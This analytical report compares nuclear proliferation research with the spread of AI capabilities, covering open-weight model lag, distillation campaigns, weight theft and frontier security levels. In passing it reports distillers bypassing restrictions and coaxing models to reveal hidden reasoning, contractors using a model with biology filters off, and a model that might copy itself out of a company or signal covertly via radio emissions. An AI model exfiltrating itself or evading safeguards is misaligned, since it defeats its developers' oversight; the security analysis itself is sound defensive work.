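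Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. A country can sign many agreements and train many scientists without building a power reactor, so it can gain skill without depending on imported fuel. But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign such agreements, so Fuhrmann's results may partly reflect existing demand for weapons. The case that sensitive assistance spreads weapons is fairly good, while ordinary civilian help could make proliferation more or less likely.

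### Rivals as customers and suppliers

Kroenig concludes that supply explains the spread of nuclear weapons better than demand, but his figures are less clear. He estimates that a long-standing rivalry raises the chance of acquiring the bomb more than nuclear assistance does, but the estimate is so imprecise that rivalry may have no effect. Alliances with nuclear powers seem to reduce the chance, with similar uncertainty. Rivalry also had no clear effect among countries that already had weapons programmes, perhaps because most had started them in response to a rival.

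Rivalry may also make a country more likely to receive assistance. In Kroenig's data, countries that had received sensitive assistance were in a long-standing rivalry 76% of the time, compared with 27% for other countries. If threatened countries look harder for help, or find more willing suppliers, then part of the apparent effect of assistance begins with rivalry. A model that treats rivalry and assistance as separate causes would not capture this.

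Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* finds that strategic motives explain suppliers' behaviour better than financial ones. States are more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country that shares an enemy with them. They are less likely to help a much weaker country, because a strong state loses more freedom of action when a weak one gets the bomb. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for its enrichment and plutonium plants, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. A state competing with the leader may therefore help a third country catch up.

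Civilian nuclear trade follows a similar pattern. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favour other democracies. His thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, adds that armed conflict between two countries reduces nuclear trade between them. It also finds that countries that had legally renounced nuclear weapons were less likely to receive nuclear technology, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them access to it.

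Commercial competition can have the same effect. Miller cites studies in which suppliers competing for customers relaxed their export standards. However, the leader can restrict such sales. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment or plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or forced the suppliers to add safeguards.

Rivalry therefore seems to make states less likely to help their enemies and more likely to help their enemies' enemies. The second effect probably matters more for the number of nuclear states, since the Soviet Union would hardly have given the United States a bomb design anyway. But a long-standing rivalry is a poor measure of a race, because two states can be hostile for years without ever trying to be first to build something. The outcome in these studies is also whether states acquire nuclear weapons, so they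 can't show whether more nuclear states make a disaster more likely.

### The help that nobody recorded

Kroenig included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it. He thinks few are missing, because secret transfers usually come to light within a few years. That may be true of whole enrichment plants, but a bomb design is much easier to hide. Investigators also look harder at countries that end up with a bomb. If another eight countries had received secret help and built no bomb, the success rate among recipients would fall from three in twelve to three in twenty.

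His data do not count theft as assistance, so the list of recipients omits the Soviet Union, despite the help it received from Fuchs and Hall. The list also omits Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both omissions make building a bomb without outside help look easier than it was, which would make the model's estimate of the effect of such help too low.

Undetected spying can mislead researchers about industry as well. In 2000 two scholars praised the optical company Carl Zeiss Jena for innovating skillfully under socialism. Historians using Stasi files have since shown that a significant part of what went into that innovation was stolen, and that the Stasi had a branch office on the company's premises.

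## Measurements and official reports: how AI capabilities spread

The Stasi's spying had been over for thirty years when economists published their estimate of what it achieved. The spread of AI is easier to follow, because developers release their models and outsiders can test them within days. Most researchers compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap between closed and open-weight models matches the gap between American and Chinese models only roughly, though people often treat them as one because the leading closed models are American and most of the best open-weight ones are Chinese. Amazon, an American company, publishes weights, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, has kept some of its strongest models closed.

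### Two months behind, or eight

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a model's weights became public and the earlier day when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. The scores come from the Progress Index, a scale made by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

Other groups use other tests. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into an index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, compares Chinese models with American ones. Two analyses cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight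 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

| Who measured it | What they compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in late 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
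| Mozilla | Open-weight models on long tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has two lag figures because a model's lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better model.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, which the centre fixed before it saw any results, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI combines its results with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

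p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems in one mathematics contest, but V4 Pro solved about 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high as V4 Pro's.

Developers can practise for tests they have seen, and published questions may end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

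Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that on 23 October 2026 the new Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, so that 60% of the index depended on private questions or answers. Claude still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46, although neither model had changed. The new tests also cover harder coding and scientific work, so the private questions and answers may not explain the whole drop.

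The scores are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. Some of the error probably shifts all the models' scores together, so their order is more reliable than the ranges suggest.

A model can also be close to the frontier in general but far behind in one dangerous skill. When its weights came out in July 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure. The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The best American models turned 20 of the flaws, on average, into attacks that could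 run any code, but K3 did this for none. On a simulated attack against a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

For late 2026, a fair estimate of the lag seems to be two to four months on general tests and six to eight months on hacking or unseen tests. The true lag behind the leading companies is longer, because Raschka's method covers only the models they have released.

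It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but according to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest in January 2025. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, estimates that the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends lasted, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but one big closed release could break the trend. Estimates of earlier gaps also depend on the tests used. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024 by Raschka's measure, but according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from March 2023. Raschka's chart starts in May 2024, so it may have been unable to show a longer lag.

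A lag of a few months matters most to people defending computer systems, who can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without restrictions. In Commey's baseline scenario for withholding a model, defenders need an average of five months to deploy protection. A defender would then have a 55% chance of being ready in time if the lag were four months, and a 75% chance if it were seven.

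### Cheaper computing and leaders who stay ahead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown proposed a theory in 2023 that predicts a lasting gap. Better chips and training methods make any given level of AI cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it. The same improvements let the leader do more with its larger budget. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level halves every six months. A developer with a quarter of the leader's budget can build today's best model in a year, but by then the leader can build one that would cost four times as much today. If the halving time is T and budgets stay constant, the laggard's delay is

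delay = T · log₂(leader's budget / laggard's budget)

The gap between the leader and other developers never closes, but the number of developers who can reach any fixed level of capability keeps growing. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level, the risk grows as more developers reach it, even though the leader is as far ahead as ever. The lead reduces this risk only if the leader can use its newer models to protect against older ones.

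The gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 is much smaller than gains in training efficiency alone would predict. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well (148 against 150). Efficiency gains could explain this by themselves only if the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every seven weeks, while older estimates for language models were closer to eight months. The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and K2.5 may look better on benchmarks than in use. Still, Chinese developers probably had some other help, whether from published research, good engineering or other companies' models.

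### What distillation copies

A developer that wants to distil a model first chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and writes a large number of problems that need it. The existing model (the teacher) answers them, and the developer throws out the bad answers. The new model (the student) then learns to predict the good ones piece by piece. For a question x and an answer made of the pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

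−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the next piece. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. The developer tests the student, finds out where it is still weak, and writes more problems.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, describes further uses of a teacher model. The teacher can write out its reasoning for the student to imitate, clean up other training data, or mark the student's own attempts. Marking is the most interesting use because the student practises for itself and doesn't have to copy the teacher's solutions.

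Distillation transfers how the teacher model handles the kinds of problems it was asked about. It doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, the software and chips that trained it, or the experience of the people who built it. The student model may also imitate the form of an expert answer without having the knowledge to produce one on a new problem. A company that relies on distillation gets a version of an existing product and has to copy again to get the next one, as the Soviet computer makers who copied IBM did.

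Distillation is common and often legal. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. CNAS objects to "adversarial" distillation, in which a company in a hostile state bypasses a developer's restrictions to train a rival model.

### The charges against six Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests through fraudulent accounts. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI also named Chinese companies. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but didn't name anyone.

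On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Many requests went through "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access and hide who is asking. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

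The agencies did not publish the underlying records, but they listed the American models they believed each company had used. Release dates from Epoch AI and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) provide a simple check on that list.

| Chinese model | Came out | Some of the American models it supposedly drew on | Do the dates fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | Only for GPT-4o, unless later versions count |
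| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Yes |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (mid-2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Not for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes, by about five weeks |

DeepSeek's entry has the most serious problem. At most three of the twelve models on its list existed when R1 first came out. A fairer reading would include later versions with the same names, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, when Claude 3.7 was already available, and its V3.2 of December 2025 came after everything on the list. However, the agencies say this distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist until the end of September, so at least one of their dates or models must be wrong.

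There are smaller signs of haste. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, though they are the same model. The agencies call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data, but DeepSeek's technical report had presented that figure as the cost of the final training run only, excluding earlier research.

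Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, but only in the last stages of training. Raschka's figures put the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is long enough to collect answers and train on them, especially for companies that can switch to collecting from a new model in a day. It is too short for Fable 5 to have shaped the main training of a very large model, which usually takes months. K3 also scored about as well as closed models from late April, so its general level of capability can be explained without Fable 5.

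The Chinese companies may still have distilled American models. American developers can see the requests that reach their servers, and three competing firms have reported similar activity. But these firms gain if Washington restricts their Chinese rivals, and a government list with impossible dates is poor evidence of how much distillation contributed to any particular model. It can't show that R1's success in January 2025 came from distilling Claude or GPT-5.

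### How much catching up does distillation explain?

When Moonshot was accused earlier of copying existing models, it replied that K3's progress came from original changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that American companies had tightened their defences by the time Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, and that the model still improved. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days with K3 to 64 days with K3.1 Pro.

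This counts against the view that Chinese models would stall without American ones to copy. However, the defences may not have stopped all copying, and Moonshot could have kept data from before they were in place. It could also have learned from other Chinese models. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability, others can freely distil it from its model.

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to the capabilities of Chinese models. CNAS explains that a direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the data. Comparing test scores doesn't settle the question, because Chinese models do best on science and coding, which may be the easiest skills to distil but may also be where their developers put most of their effort.

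CNAS nonetheless thinks the effect is large, partly because of the volume of data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, estimated that the 16 million exchanges with Claude came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI puts the set of example answers used to train R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even divided among the three companies, the extracted data would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude", but an equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, and the shares were not equal. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. At Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share was 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the set that trained R1. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies, but the argument from volume is much stronger for MiniMax.

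Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, calls K3 a true frontier model and credits Moonshot with scaling up familiar ingredients, such as data, algorithms and tools, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at hacking. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for help with attacks, leaving few good answers to copy. But hacking is also hard, and Moonshot may have given it little attention.

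Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, even though Amazon has far better access to chips than any Chinese company. The agencies do not accuse Amazon of illicitly distilling anyone's models, so a lag of about six months seems possible without illicit copying. Distillation probably shortened the lag of some Chinese models by weeks or a few months, and helped most with coding and reasoning. The agencies' phrase "critical core" is stronger than the public evidence supports.

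### Theft, leaks and hiring

The *International AI Safety Report* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, this still seems to be true of the most advanced models. Victims may have kept quiet or failed to notice, as often happens in industrial espionage. Distillation also reduces the need to steal weights, because it bypasses the protections companies have built around them.

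The best-documented theft involved technology used to build AI. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, while secretly dealing with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. He pasted the material into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Such files can help a thief learn how to train new models, which distillation doesn't teach, but they don't provide a finished model. Ding's companies would still have had to make the designs work, as Soviet engineers did with the B-29.

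Model weights have leaked, though from people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Neither model was among the most capable at the time. Both developers had shared the weights outside the company, which a company may do to win users or customers quickly.

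Hiring is harder to trace, because employees can lawfully take their general skill to a new employer. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. A court can order an engineer to return files, but he keeps the skill he gained from years of training large models. In the case histories of weapons, whether a design worked depended on people with similar experience. AI companies compete hard for experienced engineers, so hiring may spread more useful knowledge than the known thefts did.

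### Chips as a limit

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and CNAS describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing. Chinese developers respond by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and using chips made in China. Distillation also helps with the shortage, because American computers produce the training data.

In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips, a small fraction of what a leading company uses. The same day, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

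Chip shortages may be starting to slow Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) links to an earlier EconoTimes report that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027. These are forecasts, and people have predicted a widening gap before. If they prove right, it will be hard to tell whether the chip shortages or the distillation crackdown mattered more, because both intensified at about the same time.

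Controls on chips do less to stop people from using a model that already exists. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips. Most individuals could not afford that many, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent them by the hour.

### What Washington has done

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 22 April 2026. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish foreign entities that extract the abilities of American models without permission. The full House does not seem to have voted on it. A day after the committee's vote, the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation and promising to help companies defend themselves.

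For now, the companies handle most of the defence against distillation. A distiller can spread its requests over several developers and cloud providers, so that each sees only some of them. Privacy laws and contracts can limit what these firms tell one another. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't share their questions or the models' answers with the models' developers.

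In September the three agencies recommended that companies share intelligence and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. Like the CIA's faulty chips, bad answers could make a distiller check everything. But innocent customers mistaken for distillers would also get worse answers, without knowing why.

The US government has been less willing to restrict open-weight models. Mozilla reported in September that the government had debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

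### Companies that give their models away

On 1 September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. This is what one would expect if developers that are behind publish their weights because they can't win by selling access. Interconnects says the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, and calls the competition among open models brutal.

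Other release decisions fit the same explanation. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released the much stronger GPT-5, whose weights it did not publish. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights just twelve days later, so it gave up most of its chance to be the sole supplier.

Some developers publish for reasons other than racing. Some believe in open research, and a Swiss public consortium that isn't competing for first place has released its model, data and training code. Chip controls may also contribute, since a Chinese company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can let them run the model on their own chips. But nearly all the publishers closest to the frontier are companies trying to catch up, and their releases matter most for the spread of dangerous abilities. If one of them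 took the lead, it might well stop publishing.

Leading AI developers spread their capabilities by selling access to their models early. OpenAI released two major models in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and Google followed in October. Each release is useful to customers, but it also lets distillers train their own models on the new model's outputs. A developer without close rivals could wait longer to release a model, but one in a race needs the revenue and may lose customers if it waits. Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview in April, which shows that a leader can delay release when it considers a model dangerous enough.

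Competition has also led many American companies to stop showing their models' full reasoning, because rivals could train on it. Hiding the reasoning slows distillers, though some have tricked models into revealing it. It also keeps the reasoning from outside safety researchers, who might have used it to notice a model's mistakes or bad intentions.

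## Security assessments: what it costs to protect frontier AI models

Hiding a model's reasoning slows rivals who copy its answers, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. There are no confirmed thefts of the most advanced models' weights to study, so security researchers ask experts what attackers could do, then work out which defences should stop them.

Most of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed ways to steal weights that attackers had already used, along with a few that the experts considered likely or knew of from secret cases. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for weaker and stronger attackers.

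The resulting scores are rough averages of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. RAND's judgement that a system is "likely" to stop a criminal gang may be a good one, but nobody has checked it against a record of attempts.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by their resources and sets a security level (SL) to match each kind.

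| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

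Insiders have far less money than a syndicate but already have access, and RAND thinks stopping either takes a similar investment. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. RAND writes that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most SL4 operations, but is less confident about the top level, writing only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most SL5 operations.

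The framework covers 38 routes of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. An attacker needs only one of them to work. If each defence worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, an attacker who tried all 38 routes would have about a 32% chance of getting in. Each security level therefore requires a set of measures, and neglecting one can let an attacker in despite the others.

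The same measures may also become less effective over time, because AI is making attackers more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Ten criminals with good AI tools may soon be able to do what RAND expected 100 people to do.

### What SL5 would look like

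A non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies has tried to turn the top security level into engineering requirements. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The developer would do its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the model weights would be kept in "enclaves" that run only tested and approved software.

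Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 2.8 terabytes, would take about 259 days to leak through a link limited to one megabit per second, even if nobody noticed. The limit works only while models are much larger than the answers that have to cross the same boundary.

The buildings would resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence. The rooms would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and nobody could be in them alone. A skilled spy can reconstruct information from the radio signals that computers emit, so metal enclosures would weaken those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

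Parts of the design don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or opens the chips, but the makers of current commercial chips don't try to defend against physical attacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, argues that developers can build an SL5 facility now with proven technologies. The facility would use separate compartments and "data diodes", which let data flow in only one direction.

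RAND's assessment and the draft standard disagree less than they seem to, because RAND's facility would only run finished models, with fixed software and limited connections, while the standard also covers training and research. RAND recommends its design mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. The team behind the standard is now building mock data centres with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. The security level of these data centres will remain a prediction until someone tests a finished one by attacking it.

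### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND studied weights first partly because they are easier to protect. They are a few very large files, and most people who use a model never need to copy them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the methods that make AI better or cheaper to build. These methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads.

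A page of text holding the main idea of a new training method would pass through the one-megabit link in about a fortieth of a second. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all language models depend on, could also leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They considered spying through people the most serious threat. The new report adds six routes to RAND's original 38, including questioning employees without their realising it, recruiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

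SL2 already requires the developer to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks. Ideas can't be confined this way because researchers need them to do their jobs, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter at each level. At SL2, teams informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. At SL5, nobody with access to one of the most secret compartments may enter another.

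A stolen idea is also useful for longer than a stolen model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods roughly halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing, and could use the improvements again in its next model. But it would still need chips, data and engineers who can make the methods work. A criminal group would usually gain more from the weights, while a state or company close behind the leader might gain more from the ideas.

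Twenty experts, ten of them in person, attended the workshop behind this second assessment. It took place in May 2025, so their views of attackers predate the latest AI hacking tools. The experts agreed on the basic measures but not on the expensive ones. Most of those from the intelligence world considered soundproof and radio-shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. Each group may have been generalising from the attackers it knew.

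### Where the leading developers stand

No developer has published an audit against RAND's levels. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with some well below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly SL3 a year later. If these estimates are right, the developers can stop most criminals but not a determined state.

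These estimates are not fully independent, because they come partly from people whose careers involve arguing that security is too weak. Thiergart leads the work on the SL5 standard, and members of RAND's 2024 team also wrote a proposal for a national security programme, published by IFP, a Washington think tank. They do know the companies better than most outsiders.

The companies' own documents only partly describe their security. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims for strong protection of its weights against most attackers, but it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. It plans to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements that would amount to "major hardening" by July 2027. OpenAI's safety framework promises extra security during development for any model that reaches its highest risk category, but *Closing the AI Security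 Gap* says the details are vague or missing. IFP found in 2025 that Google DeepMind was planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

Recent lapses suggest that ordinary mistakes are still a problem. In March 2026 a badly configured website revealed Anthropic's Mythos Preview model early, and the company also accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April it learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw was open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the route the same day. Nobody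 took the weights, but a person with access to an unfiltered model can do harm without them.

### What security does to research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2) to impose little burden, and expect the burden to become noticeable at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, security measures change how people work.

AI researchers usually change some code, run it, look at the result and try again. The draft standard bans this kind of interactive programming inside the enclaves, where all code must pass testing before it runs. Compartmentalisation also slows research, because someone who knows only one part of a project can't see that a colleague's method would solve a problem in another part. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of American secret programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

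Nobody has published a measurement of what it costs to protect frontier AI models. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated environments to find out how much they slow its work, but it hasn't reported a figure. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of this project by four and a half months to free staff for more immediate improvements. The company also said then that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had finished the first phase and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little on physical security.

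Protecting the machines seems much less burdensome than restricting the people. NVIDIA tested its own chips and found that encrypting the data inside them barely slowed a model once it was answering questions steadily.

If a developer is four months ahead in a race and strict security slows its research by a sixth, it loses two months of its lead over a year. A theft that wiped out the lead would erase all four months. So if the lead is all that matters, the security is worthwhile only if it lowers the year's chance of such a theft by more than 50 percentage points. With a twelve-month lead, the threshold is about 17 points. In the race models, theft by a laggard and a slowdown by the leader have the same effect, since both narrow the gap.

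### Vetting and talent

Groves hired people for the Manhattan Project whom he might otherwise have refused, and AI companies face the same choice. Thiergart says a very large share of their technical staff are not American citizens and some are probably irreplaceable. Government clearances take too long for the industry, and most engineers would refuse to move to a remote secure site.

Vetting is also error-prone. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its checks catch 90% of spies but wrongly flag 2% of everyone else. The company would flag about 100 innocent people to find four or five spies. Investigating everyone flagged would take time, and some of the innocent people would leave for a competitor.

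The draft standard tries to limit this by grading jobs from one to five by their access to sensitive models. Everyone fills in a disclosure form based on the one for government clearances, but only people in the top two grades have their acquaintances interviewed. A private company can't consult intelligence files, however, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private vetting could stop a top-priority state operation.

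Some of the stricter measures would affect researchers' private lives. At SL4, researchers would have to report certain relationships and accept limits on foreign travel, and at SL5 they might have to live on site. A company that adopted these rules alone would probably lose researchers to companies that didn't.

### Secrecy and outside review

Outside safety reviewers need access to the things that security is meant to restrict. Giving more people access increases the risk of a leak, but restricting access makes it harder to notice that a model is dangerous. To save capacity on the enclave's slow link, the draft standard suggests removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. A reviewer who wanted to read that reasoning would have to work inside, under the same rules as the staff.

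Developers can partly solve this by showing a few trusted reviewers what they hide from the public. When Anthropic (2025) published a report on the risks of its models, it removed some passages but gave METR the full text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. It has since promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. This is better than secrecy alone, but the public has to trust reviewers the company helps choose, and other researchers can't check their reasoning.

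Security can also help safety, because a model that tried to copy itself out of the company would meet many of the same barriers as a spy. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and note that advanced models might use radio emissions to communicate secretly.

### Customers and construction

A developer earns money by letting millions of people send requests to its models, and each connection gives attackers a possible way in. The SL5 network allows no public access. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words each second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular service. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could serve customers at SL5.

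The draft standard argues that leading models will soon be worth more for automating research than for selling access. If so, a developer could keep its best model for internal use and sell access to a weaker one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a similar approach for now, in which companies give stronger protection to the riskiest models they use only internally. That would cost little revenue, and some of these models have no safety training. But a company in a close race may need to sell access to its best model to pay for the next one.

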